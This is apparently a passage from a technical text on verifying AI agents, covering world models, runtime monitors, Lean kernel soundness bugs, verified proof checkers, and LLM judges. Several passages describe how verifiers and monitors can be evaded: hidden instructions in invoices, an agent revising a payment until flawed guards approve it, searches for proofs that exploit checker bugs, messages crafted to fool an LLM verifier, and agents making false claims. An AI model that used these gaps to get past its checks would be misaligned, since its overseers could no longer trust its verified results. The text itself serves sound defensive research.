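The most ambitious proposal for making both the specification and the environment model explicit comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, and that its developers should provide a quantitative guarantee with three parts:

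- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a bound on probability that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The AI itself does not have to be interpretable, as long as the verifier can establish the guarantee.

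Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to *over-approximate* what can happen. In the notation above, *M* should contain all of *W* and may contain more. They recommend over-approximating human behaviour in particular, because a model that predicted it precisely would be extremely complex, and they doubt anybody could understand it. The world model can instead apply havoc to human behaviour by containing a set of things a person might do, and the verifier must prove the specification for all of them.

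Over-approximation can make a verifier reject actions that would have been safe, as the repeated bank order illustrates. Suppose the engineer changes the environment model so that the bank may carry out any order once or twice. To stay sound, the check must count each payment twice and accept it only if *T* + 2*a* ≤ 1,000. The first $400 payment raises *T* to 800, so the check rejects the second. It would also reject a $600 payment on a day with no others. The company could avoid these rejections by putting a unique number on every order and having the bank ignore repeats, but the proof would then depend on the bank doing so.

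### Is the world too complex to model?

One objection is that nobody can build an accurate enough world model, because the world is too complicated and small errors grow quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies.

One response is to include uncertainty in the world model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This accounts for model error, but the guarantee can become very weak. With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the bound is about 37%. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, and the hardest part to estimate is the probability of unforeseen events.

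They also argue that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But the verifier's task is harder, because it needs a model that covers every way the AI could cause harm, and needs it before the AI acts, while the AI needs only one plan that works and can adjust it as events unfold.

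Proponents finally reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, since tests assume that deployment will resemble the test conditions. But a written assumption can still be false. The method is worth the effort when people can check the assumptions more easily than they can check the system's behaviour directly. That is plausible for a payment system with a handful of assumptions about a bank, but much less so for an adviser whose specification is "no human comes to harm".

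Even perfect knowledge of physics would leave gaps in such a case because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. "Harm" is also hard to define, and a measurable substitute may no longer match it once a capable system optimises for that substitute. They reply that other approaches need a specification too, that AI can help to write and criticise specifications, and that it is often easier to define safety for a whole system than for its parts. For example, a car collision is easier to define than the correct classification of every object in the car's camera images.

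Their suggestions for early use are much narrower than preventing all harm. They include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot produce certain pathogens. For tasks like these, engineers can write down most of the specification, and the guarantee covers only what they write down.

### Monitoring the assumptions

If engineers can't prove that an assumption will always hold, they can check it while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend connecting proofs made before deployment with such checks, drawing on earlier work by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues. Their example is a self-driving car verified for certain roads, weather and traffic. Monitors check whether these conditions still hold and hand control to a backup system if any condition is about to fail. The backup has a smaller specification, such as avoiding collisions,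 and its proof relies on weaker assumptions.

For the purchasing agent, a monitor could read the bank balance after each payment and stop all further payments if the amount withdrawn differs from *T*. Suppose the day's first order is for $400 and the bank pays it twice. The monitor detects that $800 has been withdrawn when *T* is 400, and stops the agent while spending is still within the limit. But if the first order is for $600, the second payment brings the total to $1,200, which is over the limit, before the monitor can detect the error. As in a Simplex system, the guarantee holds only if the monitor acts in time.

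A monitor also checks only the assumptions that somebody listed. Comparing balances would not reveal that a fraudster had changed an approved supplier's account number, because the right amount would still leave the payer's account.

Many monitors can give only a degree of confidence. Suppose three monitors report confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 that their assumptions hold, and that each is *calibrated*, meaning that an assumption reported at 0.99 holds 99% of the time. The probabilities of failure add up to 0.06, so all three assumptions hold together with probability at least 0.94. The probability that all three hold cannot exceed 0.97, the lowest of the three confidences, and would be about 0.941 if the failures were independent. If the proof from these assumptions is correct, the specification also holds with probability at least 0.94. The weak point is calibration, because a monitor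 calibrated on ordinary days may report 0.99 during an attack designed to deceive it.

### A guarantee about a learned model

Engineers can also learn the model from recorded runs. Pro2Guard, since renamed ProbGuard, does this for an agent's behaviour in its surroundings. According to Dantas and colleagues, it represents the runs as a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. During a new run, it uses the chain to forecast violations and warn of them.

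Suppose records of a purchasing agent with no hard limit show that, when the day's total is above $600 and a $400 invoice is waiting, the agent drafts the payment half the time and sends 40% of those drafts. The probability of breaking the limit is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 before the draft and 0.4 after it. A monitor that warns at 0.3 does so only after the draft. One that warns at 0.1 does so before the draft, but also warns in more runs that would have ended safely. In tests on autonomous driving, Pro2Guard warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation with no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds before at stricter thresholds. In household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%.

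The guarantee is of a type called *probably approximately correct*, which means that, with enough data, the learned quantities are probably close to the true ones. Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 independent observations are enough to estimate a single probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The guarantee bounds the error from limited data, but it does not ensure that the agent will avoid violations or that a warning will arrive in time to stop one.

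It also doesn't cover a change in the agent or its surroundings, because the new runs would no longer come from the distribution that produced the records. The choice of states also affects which violations the monitor can predict. Suppose 1% of recorded invoices contained hidden instructions that always led to a bad payment, and the other 99% were harmless. If the states don't distinguish the two kinds, the chain gives every invoice a 1% risk. This is correct on average, and more data would confirm it, but the monitor wouldn't flag an invoice that was certain to cause a violation.

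Koohestani's AgentGuard, which Dantas and colleagues also describe, keeps updating its model while the agent runs. Its estimates can therefore reflect a change in the agent's behaviour, but only after it has behaved in the new way often enough to supply the data.

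## Can the verifier's own code be trusted?

The guard on the purchasing agent is a few lines long, so an engineer can read all of it. The program that checks a proof about the guard is much larger and can also have bugs. Moon and Varshney include Dafny in their trusted base because a bug in Dafny could cause it to accept a false theorem about PocketFlow.

A single bug that lets a proof checker accept a false statement can be enough to prove anything. Suppose the checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 5,000 gives 0 = 5,000, so the checker would also accept a proof that an agent that has paid out $5,000 has paid out nothing and is within its limit. Anyone who finds the bug can get a certificate for any system in the same way.

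### A small checker for large proofs

Discovering that 8,633 is not prime can take a long search, but anyone given the factors 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Even if the search program is full of bugs, the multiplication will expose any wrong factors it returns.

Lean separates search from checking in the same way. A person or an AI model writes a proof script, which may use automated search. A large program called the *elaborator* turns the script into a *proof term*, an expression that spells out every inference. A statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so a much smaller program, the *kernel*, can check the proof by checking that the proof term has the right type. The model, the search and the elaborator stay outside the trusted base because the kernel should reject any bad term they produce. Dafny, by contrast, translates a program and its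 specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automated solver. No small kernel rechecks the result, so users must trust both the translation and the solver.

A Lean file can also contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean processes the file and help build its proofs. A malicious metaprogram could interfere with a kernel running in the same process. For proofs that may be intended to deceive, Lean's developers recommend the tool comparator. It works on an exported copy of the proof, which is only data and so cannot run code. It also compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and checks which axioms the proof uses.

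A small checker may still need a large computer. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard for his opinion on its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as he describes in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He compiled the code in a sandbox, in case it deleted files, and ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

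### The kernel bugs of July 2026

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to get a proof of any statement accepted, but it had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to do this. The bug did not affect people who used comparator.

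The next bug allowed a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found one that doesn't.

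Lean's official kernel accepted Kumar's invalid proof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in the programming language Rust. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written a week later by Lean's chief architect, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain data-type definitions. The old nanoda checked that part but failed to check a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official kernel didn't check.

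On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it as version 4.32.2. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), warned that the exploit worked even through comparator and urged users to update nanoda as well. Jeremy Chen had separately reported the nanoda bug, which had been fixed a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

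De Moura concluded that the mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. He also concluded that checking with a second kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. He rejected a proposal to restrict metaprograms so that nobody could express the attack, because an attacker can bypass the elaborator by writing the compiled proof files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad terms by itself. Similarly, the purchasing agent's limit should hold even if the model drafts a bad payment.

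The notes for the August release, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), list fixes for six kernel bugs that were, or might have been, soundness bugs, including the two from July. Four did not affect comparator users. The other two survived export and could cause comparator to give a wrong result unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

### What a second checker adds

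Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in 10,000 proofs that contain an accidental error. If their failures are statistically independent, both accept only one such proof in 100 million, so using both gives strong protection against such errors.

The calculation does not apply to a search for an invalid proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accept. The risk from accidental errors depends on how likely they are to produce such a proof, but a search succeeds if there is even one that it can find. In July 2026, both checkers accepted Kumar's invalid proof.

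The two sets can overlap even if the bugs are different. Suppose the company puts two guards on the purchasing agent. The first does not check who receives a refund. The second checks the recipient's name but not the account number. Both would approve a refund that names an approved supplier but goes to a stranger's account. Few honest mistakes would take this form, but an agent that revises its proposal after each rejection could arrive at it.

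So far the danger comes from people who direct a model to look for gaps in the verifier. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), an account by a Lean developer, reports no case of an AI agent trying to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked. That is reassuring about present agents, but it does not bound the risk from a model trained with a reward whenever a checker accepts its proof.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) questioned whether separate checkers are worthwhile. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. But two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further kernel mistakes that an AI search had just found. One of these was the second bug in the August notes that survived export, so comparator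 would have missed it with the official kernel alone.

Paulson prefers a design by Robin Milner that stores no proof terms. The programming language ensures that only the kernel's inference rules can create a value of the type "theorem". Not storing proofs saves a great deal of memory, but it leaves no proof to export. Export is useful because moving the proof into a separate process was enough to defeat four of the six bugs in the August notes.

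Paulson's other criticism is harder to answer. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, which other systems derive from a few simple axioms. The derivations are laborious, but they take place outside the kernel, so a mistake in one cannot create a contradiction. The Collatz bug was in the part of Lean's kernel that handles these data types. Breitner agrees that the bookkeeping there is intricate but considers the theory behind it sound. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify the kernel's logic.

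The protection a second checker adds also depends on where its code came from. Lean4Lean, a third checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because Mario Carneiro had ported the affected code from that kernel, so running both gave no extra protection against the bug.

### Proving the checker correct

If *B* is empty, then *A* ∩ *B* is empty too, however many bugs the other checker has. Showing that *B* is empty means proving that the checker never accepts an invalid proof.

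Carneiro (2024) set out to verify the code of a proof checker, *Lean4Lean*. He wrote the checker in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so that Lean could also check theorems about the checker's code. Lean4Lean ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The verification consists of a formal description of Lean's logic and a proof that the program follows it.

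The work also exposed an error in the theory. An earlier proof by Carneiro included *unique typing*, the claim that if an expression has two types, those types are equal. One of the proof's technical lemmas was wrong, so Carneiro downgraded unique typing to a conjecture. Lean's logic can still be shown to be consistent by another route, but proving that the checker is correct requires some form of the conjecture.

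When the Collatz bug appeared, the proof about Lean4Lean did not yet cover the data types involved. De Moura expected that extending the proof to them would have revealed the bug, because the proof would have failed there. Lean4Lean closely copies the official kernel, which makes it less useful as an independent check, but trying to verify it can uncover faults in the official kernel. In December 2026 Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had yet published it.

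Breitner did not want to wait, and first tried a *verifying* checker, which produces a new justification each time it runs instead of relying on one proof that covers every input, as a verified checker does. Breitner's prototype, written with Claude, represented every Lean expression *e* as a set [*e*]. Whenever it concluded that *e* has type *t*, it also had to derive [*e*] ∈ [*t*] from the rules of set theory. After a few weeks the prototype could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

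The successor, con-leche, is a verified checker. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) states the theorem that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, a false statement corresponds to an empty set, and a proof of it would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can never accept a proof of a contradiction. The guarantee does not slow the checker down. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

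The theorem removes programming mistakes in con-leche's own checking code from the trusted base. It leaves three other things to trust.

1. *The checker of the proof.* The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. In principle, a kernel bug could have hidden a mistake in that proof. An invalid proof would then get past con-leche only if con-leche itself was faulty and the proof of its consistency had also exploited a bug in the official kernel.
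2. *The compiler and runtime.* The theorem is about con-leche's algorithm, and a faulty compiler could turn a correct algorithm into a wrong program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a tool called Aeneas to prove that the result, con-ron, refines con-leche's algorithm. Con-leche and con-ron depend on different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to share a bug.
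3. *The set theory.* The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is free of contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so an assumption of this kind always remains.

Mathematicians know fairly precisely what the last assumption requires. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent after adding infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. They also show that Lean and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. For someone verifying a payment agent, a contradiction in set theory is surely the smallest remaining risk.

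### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These checkers were soon run on a much larger proof. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day, before anyone could have read it all.

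The hypothesis is a short statement that was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Programs did the remaining checks, and each one ruled out a different way a false proof might have passed.

| Check | What it excluded |
|---|---|
| Two tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement | A proof of some other statement |
| A listing of the axioms found only Lean's three standard ones | A hidden assumption |
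| The kernels worked on an exported copy of the proof | Interference by malicious code in the source files |
| Nanoda and other independent checkers accepted the proof | A bug in the official kernel alone |
| Con-leche and con-ron accepted the proof | A coding mistake shared by the other checkers, or a flaw in Lean's logic |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda checked the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in about 28 minutes on 80 threads, while con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one data type in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof. The older versions were incomplete but still sound. Anyone who requires several checkers to agree will see this happen more often, because one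 checker that cannot handle a proof is enough to hold it up.

Michael Rubinstein repeated the work on servers at the University of Waterloo from Alpöge's published files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all the files compiled, and that nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend and found no errors. Rubinstein later confirmed a version of the proof shortened to 76,000 lines.

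The checks show that the theorem is true but don't explain why. Rubinstein is also writing a conventional account of the proof, with help from several AI models. Two days after the announcement, that account was 265 pages long and still assumed thirteen hypotheses without proving them, although the Lean proof covers everything. An outer verifier can work without such an explanation, because a company that wants its agent to stay within $1,000 a day only needs a guarantee that it will.

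The Riemann hypothesis was in one respect an easy case, because many people had already examined the statement. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 results came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

### Bugs outside the kernel

A correct kernel is not enough if a proof relies on other code. The security company Trail of Bits found such a case while using GPT-5.6 to review Lean's source code, and turned it into a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean has two versions of the function that extracts part of a string, a logical definition used in proofs and a fast compiled version. For a certain extreme input, the definition returned an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole string. A proof that used both could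 show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and derive Fermat's theorem from this contradiction.

The kernel made no mistake here. A Lean proof can rely on unchecked results from compiled code, but only by adding an extra axiom, which puts the compiler in the trusted base. Lean lists a proof's axioms on request, so readers can check for this one. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The flaw could not have affected that result, because the proof depends only on the three standard axioms.

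Verified software has to run, so it cannot avoid compiled code in the same way. Earlier in 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format in Lean, and proved it correct. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* reports that fuzzing lean-zip revealed two bugs. One was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. It was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which the agents had never verified, and let an attacker exhaust the computer's memory.

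Neither bug contradicts anything the agents proved. The overflow was in the trusted base, and the memory problem was in code that no theorem covered, so the remedies differ. Repairing the runtime fixes the overflow without changing the proofs, but preventing bugs like the memory problem requires a new specification for the archive reader and a new proof.

Researchers had seen the same pattern in verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three of these systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on assumptions about things such as files and network messages. None was in the verified protocols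 that coordinate the computers.

The purchasing agent has a boundary like this where its code sends orders to the bank and reads the confirmations. An engineer with limited testing time should therefore test this boundary rather than the arithmetic that the induction already covers.

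## Can a verifier that is itself a learned model be sound?

Lean's kernel can check a proof because mathematicians have stated exactly what counts as one, but nobody has an exact specification for a request like "find the face wash that men's magazines rate best and buy it on Amazon". For tasks like this, developers often use another language model as the judge. No theorem guarantees that such a judge's verdicts are correct, so people usually measure its error rate by comparing its verdicts with human labels.

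### How well learned judges perform

The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues is a well-documented example of a learned verifier. An early version wrote its scoring criteria and applied them in a single model call, and it tended to produce lenient criteria that the agent had already met. The current version therefore writes the criteria before it receives the run. It then scores the run twice, once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots, and treats a difference between the scores as a sign of a possible false claim. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page in its screenshots gave 2.8%. Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

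To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues created CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 human-labelled runs of Fara-7B, a small agent model that operates websites. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs. Annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled the other 106, with at least two people judging each run.

Raw agreement with such labels can mislead. If 80% of runs fail, a verifier that rejects everything agrees with people 80% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

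κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if both sides gave their verdicts at random, each at its own usual rate. Suppose a person and a verifier each accept 20 of the same 100 runs. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.63. The verifier that rejects everything has a κ of 0.

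The table compares the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge gives a language model the screenshots and the agent's final answer, and WebJudge gives it the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. Each cell lists the result for the in-house runs first, then the Browserbase runs.

| Verifier | Language model | False accepts (%) | False rejects (%) | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
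| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45 / 60 | 24 / 12 | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10 / 28 | 44 / 18 | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 / 40 | 33 / 12 | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 / 26 | 57 / 29 | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 / 8 | 32 / 31 | 0.64 / 0.58 |

Part of the Universal Verifier's lead comes from its newer language model. When WebVoyager used the same model, its false-accept rate on the in-house runs fell from 45% to 10%, but its false-reject rate nearly doubled. The Universal Verifier still had the fewest false accepts and the highest κ on both sets, but it rejected about a third of the good runs. Its 8% false-accept rate on the other set is a better guide to new tasks than its 1% on the in-house runs, because Rosset and colleagues refined the design on the in-house runs.

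Even with a false-accept rate of 8%, many of the runs a verifier accepts can be failures if most runs fail. The published rates imply that people judged only about 17% of the Browserbase runs successful. Out of 100 such runs, the verifier would accept about 12 of the 17 successful ones and 7 of the 83 failed ones, so more than a third of the runs it accepted would be failures.

### Errors in the labels

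The human labels are uncertain too. Browserbase's annotators judged each run twice, first without the verifier's verdict and then after reading the verdict and its reasons. The κ of 0.58 measures the verifier's agreement with the second set of labels. Its agreement with the first set was only 0.39, while two annotators working without the verdict agreed with each other at 0.57. The verifier therefore matched the level of human agreement only after annotators had read its verdict and reasons.

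Of the 34 outcome labels that annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier had found failures that people missed. One annotator, for example, reported that an agent looking for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions had overlooked a cheaper one in its own search results. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. With the changed labels, the false-reject rate fell from 62% to 35%, while the false-accept rate stayed about the same.

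Rosset and colleagues also audited AgentRewardBench, an older collection of 1,302 runs with expert labels. Their own expert re-examined 30 runs labeled "successful" and judged that 8 had failed. In one of these, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. If their expert is right, a verifier that reproduced the old labels perfectly would be wrong in roughly a quarter of its acceptances, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

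Even with perfect labels, agreement is an average over the labelled runs, so it can change when the runs do. WebVoyager's judge reached a κ of 0.70 on 300 tasks, equal to the agreement between people. On the Browserbase runs, the version with GPT-4o reached 0.13. The tasks, the agent and the judge's language model all differed, so the drop has no single clear cause, but the first result did not predict the second. CUAVerifierBench covers only one small agent, so its rates may not hold for a stronger one. The Universal Verifier is also unsound by the strict definition, because it accepted some bad runs.

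### A guarantee about the other error

Statistical methods can turn a judge's scores into a decision rule with a guaranteed error rate, but it matters which error the guarantee covers. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start with any verifier that scores a run after each step, and decide after each score whether to flag the run as a likely failure. If *S*₁, ..., *S*ₜ are the scores so far, they calculate

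*M*ₜ = *p*₀(*S*₁, ..., *S*ₜ) / *p*₁(*S*₁, ..., *S*ₜ),

where *p*₀ is the probability of these scores in a run that will fail and *p*₁ is their probability in a run that will succeed.

Suppose each score is either high or low and doesn't depend on the earlier scores. Low scores make up 60% of scores in failing runs and 20% in successful ones. *M* starts at 1. Each low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so three low scores in a row bring it to 27. In a successful run, the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so *M* does not grow on average. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that a non-negative quantity of this kind, starting at 1, ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A rule that flags a run when *M* reaches 20 therefore flags at most 5% of successful runs, however long they last and however often the rule checks them.

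In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from labelled runs. They then use a separate group of successful runs to set the threshold, based on the highest value that *M* reached in each. Setting the threshold this way corrects for errors in the estimated ratio. To keep false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 59 successful runs in this group, because 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

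A false alarm here is a false reject, a good run that E-valuator flags. The guarantee limits only how often this happens, so a rule that never flagged anything would satisfy it. This makes it a probabilistic form of completeness, not of soundness. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit on false alarms at 40%. E-valuator flagged 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failing ones. The other 22% of failing runs passed, and the guarantee puts no limit on that figure.

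A user who cares more about false accepts can swap the two hypotheses, as Sadhuka and colleagues note, and bound the share of failing runs that escape detection. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) bounds a similar error for systems that generate an answer, check it and revise it. Its bound limits the probability that such a system releases an answer to a task it cannot reliably solve. (It may still release a wrong answer to a task it usually gets right.)

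Both methods depend on reference data that resemble deployment runs. If a company calibrated a judge on last year's bad invoices, the bound would hold for similar invoices but not for new kinds written to deceive the judge.

### A bound against every strategy

An interactive proof needs no reference data, because its error bound comes from the verifier's own random choices. The coin-flipping test of Goldwasser and colleagues works this way. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler example, a test for checking the product of two matrices that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977.

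Suppose a language model reports that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, where each matrix has *d* rows and *d* columns. Recomputing the product by the school method takes *d*³ multiplications. Freivalds' test instead flips a coin for each entry of a vector *t*, so that each entry is 0 or 1, and accepts if

*A*(*Bt*) = *Ct*.

This takes only 3*d*² multiplications. For *d* = 1,000, that is 3 million instead of 1 billion.

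For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model outputs 51 instead of 50. With *t* = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), so the test rejects the product. With *t* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the test misses the error. The test catches the error for two of the four possible values of *t*.

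If *C* is wrong, at least half of the possible 0/1 vectors *t* reveal the error, however large the matrices are. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. Since *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *D*ⱼₖ. If every entry of *t* except *t*ₖ is held fixed, entry *j* of *Dt* is a constant plus *D*ⱼₖ*t*ₖ. It takes different values for *t*ₖ = 0 and *t*ₖ = 1, so at most one of those values is zero. The test passes only if every entry of *Dt* is zero, so a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/2. It passes five rounds with independently drawn vectors with probability at most 1/32, or about 3.1%.

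This bound holds for every wrong matrix, however the model produced it, as long as the model outputs *C* before the coin flips. If the model received *t* = (1, 0) in advance, the check would miss any errors it put in the second column.

Random checks are much weaker when an error stays in one place. If the conference schedule breaks only one of its 20 requirements, it takes 59 random checks to bring the probability of missing the conflict below 5%, while checking every requirement once takes only 20. If each check exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, roughly 3/ρ checks are enough to reduce the probability of missing it to 5%. For the schedule, ρ is 1/20, but for Freivalds' test it is 1/2 even if only one entry in a million is wrong, because multiplying by *t* includes that entry in the result half the time.

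### When the verifier makes mistakes

In Freivalds' test, ordinary code does the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues asked what guarantee survives when the verifier sometimes carries out a check wrongly, as a tired person might. Their theorem needs two numbers, which the user must supply and justify:

- *q*, an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes a check that the verifier carries out correctly;
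- *c*, a lower bound on the probability that the verifier carries out the check correctly, whatever the other side has written.

A check exposes a false claim if the verifier carries it out correctly and the claim then fails, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). In the worst case, every bungled check passes. The probability that a false claim passes is therefore at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

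The verifier keeps an evidence value that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q̄* after each passed check. It rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts once the value reaches 1/δ. For a false claim, the value cannot grow on average, because each check multiplies it by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise sets it to zero. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the verifier ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, whatever strategy the other side uses, including one that adapts to earlier questions. Because *q* can come from the structure of the task, this bound needs no data from past runs. E-valuator has to estimate its evidence from such data, so it cannot rely on Ville's inequality and also takes its threshold from past runs.

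For Freivalds' test, *q* is 1/2. If *c* is 0.9, then *q̄* is 0.55, and the soundness error after five passed checks is 0.55⁵, or 5.03%. A sixth check lowers it to 2.8%. But each check also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. If an honest model supplies a usable answer with probability at least *a* in each round, a true claim passes *n* rounds with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. With *a* = 0.99, *c* = 0.9 and *n* = 6, this lower bound is only about 50%.

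Several small checks can have a lower soundness error than one thorough check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of 20-by-20 matrices with the same total effort. Multiplying the matrices directly is exact, but they assume a person does it correctly 93.8% of the time, which gives a soundness error of 6.2%. Five rounds of Freivalds' test, each assumed to be over 99% reliable, give a soundness error of 3.3% and accept a true product at least 91.1% of the time. They chose these reliabilities for illustration and did not measure them.

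If the verifier is a language model, *q* can stay the same, but *c* becomes very hard to justify. The bound *c* has to hold after every possible dialogue, including one in which the other side words its answers to make the check go wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over tasks is no evidence for such a bound. If some message makes the model pass a check every time, *c* is 0 for that message and *q̄* is 1, so a passed check adds no evidence.

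Nobody can currently rule out such messages for a large language model. The networks in the VNN-COMP contest are far smaller. The bounds that Wadhwa and colleagues calculated with BEAVER each hold for a single prompt, but here the party being checked writes part of the prompt, so a bound for one prompt doesn't cover everything it could write.

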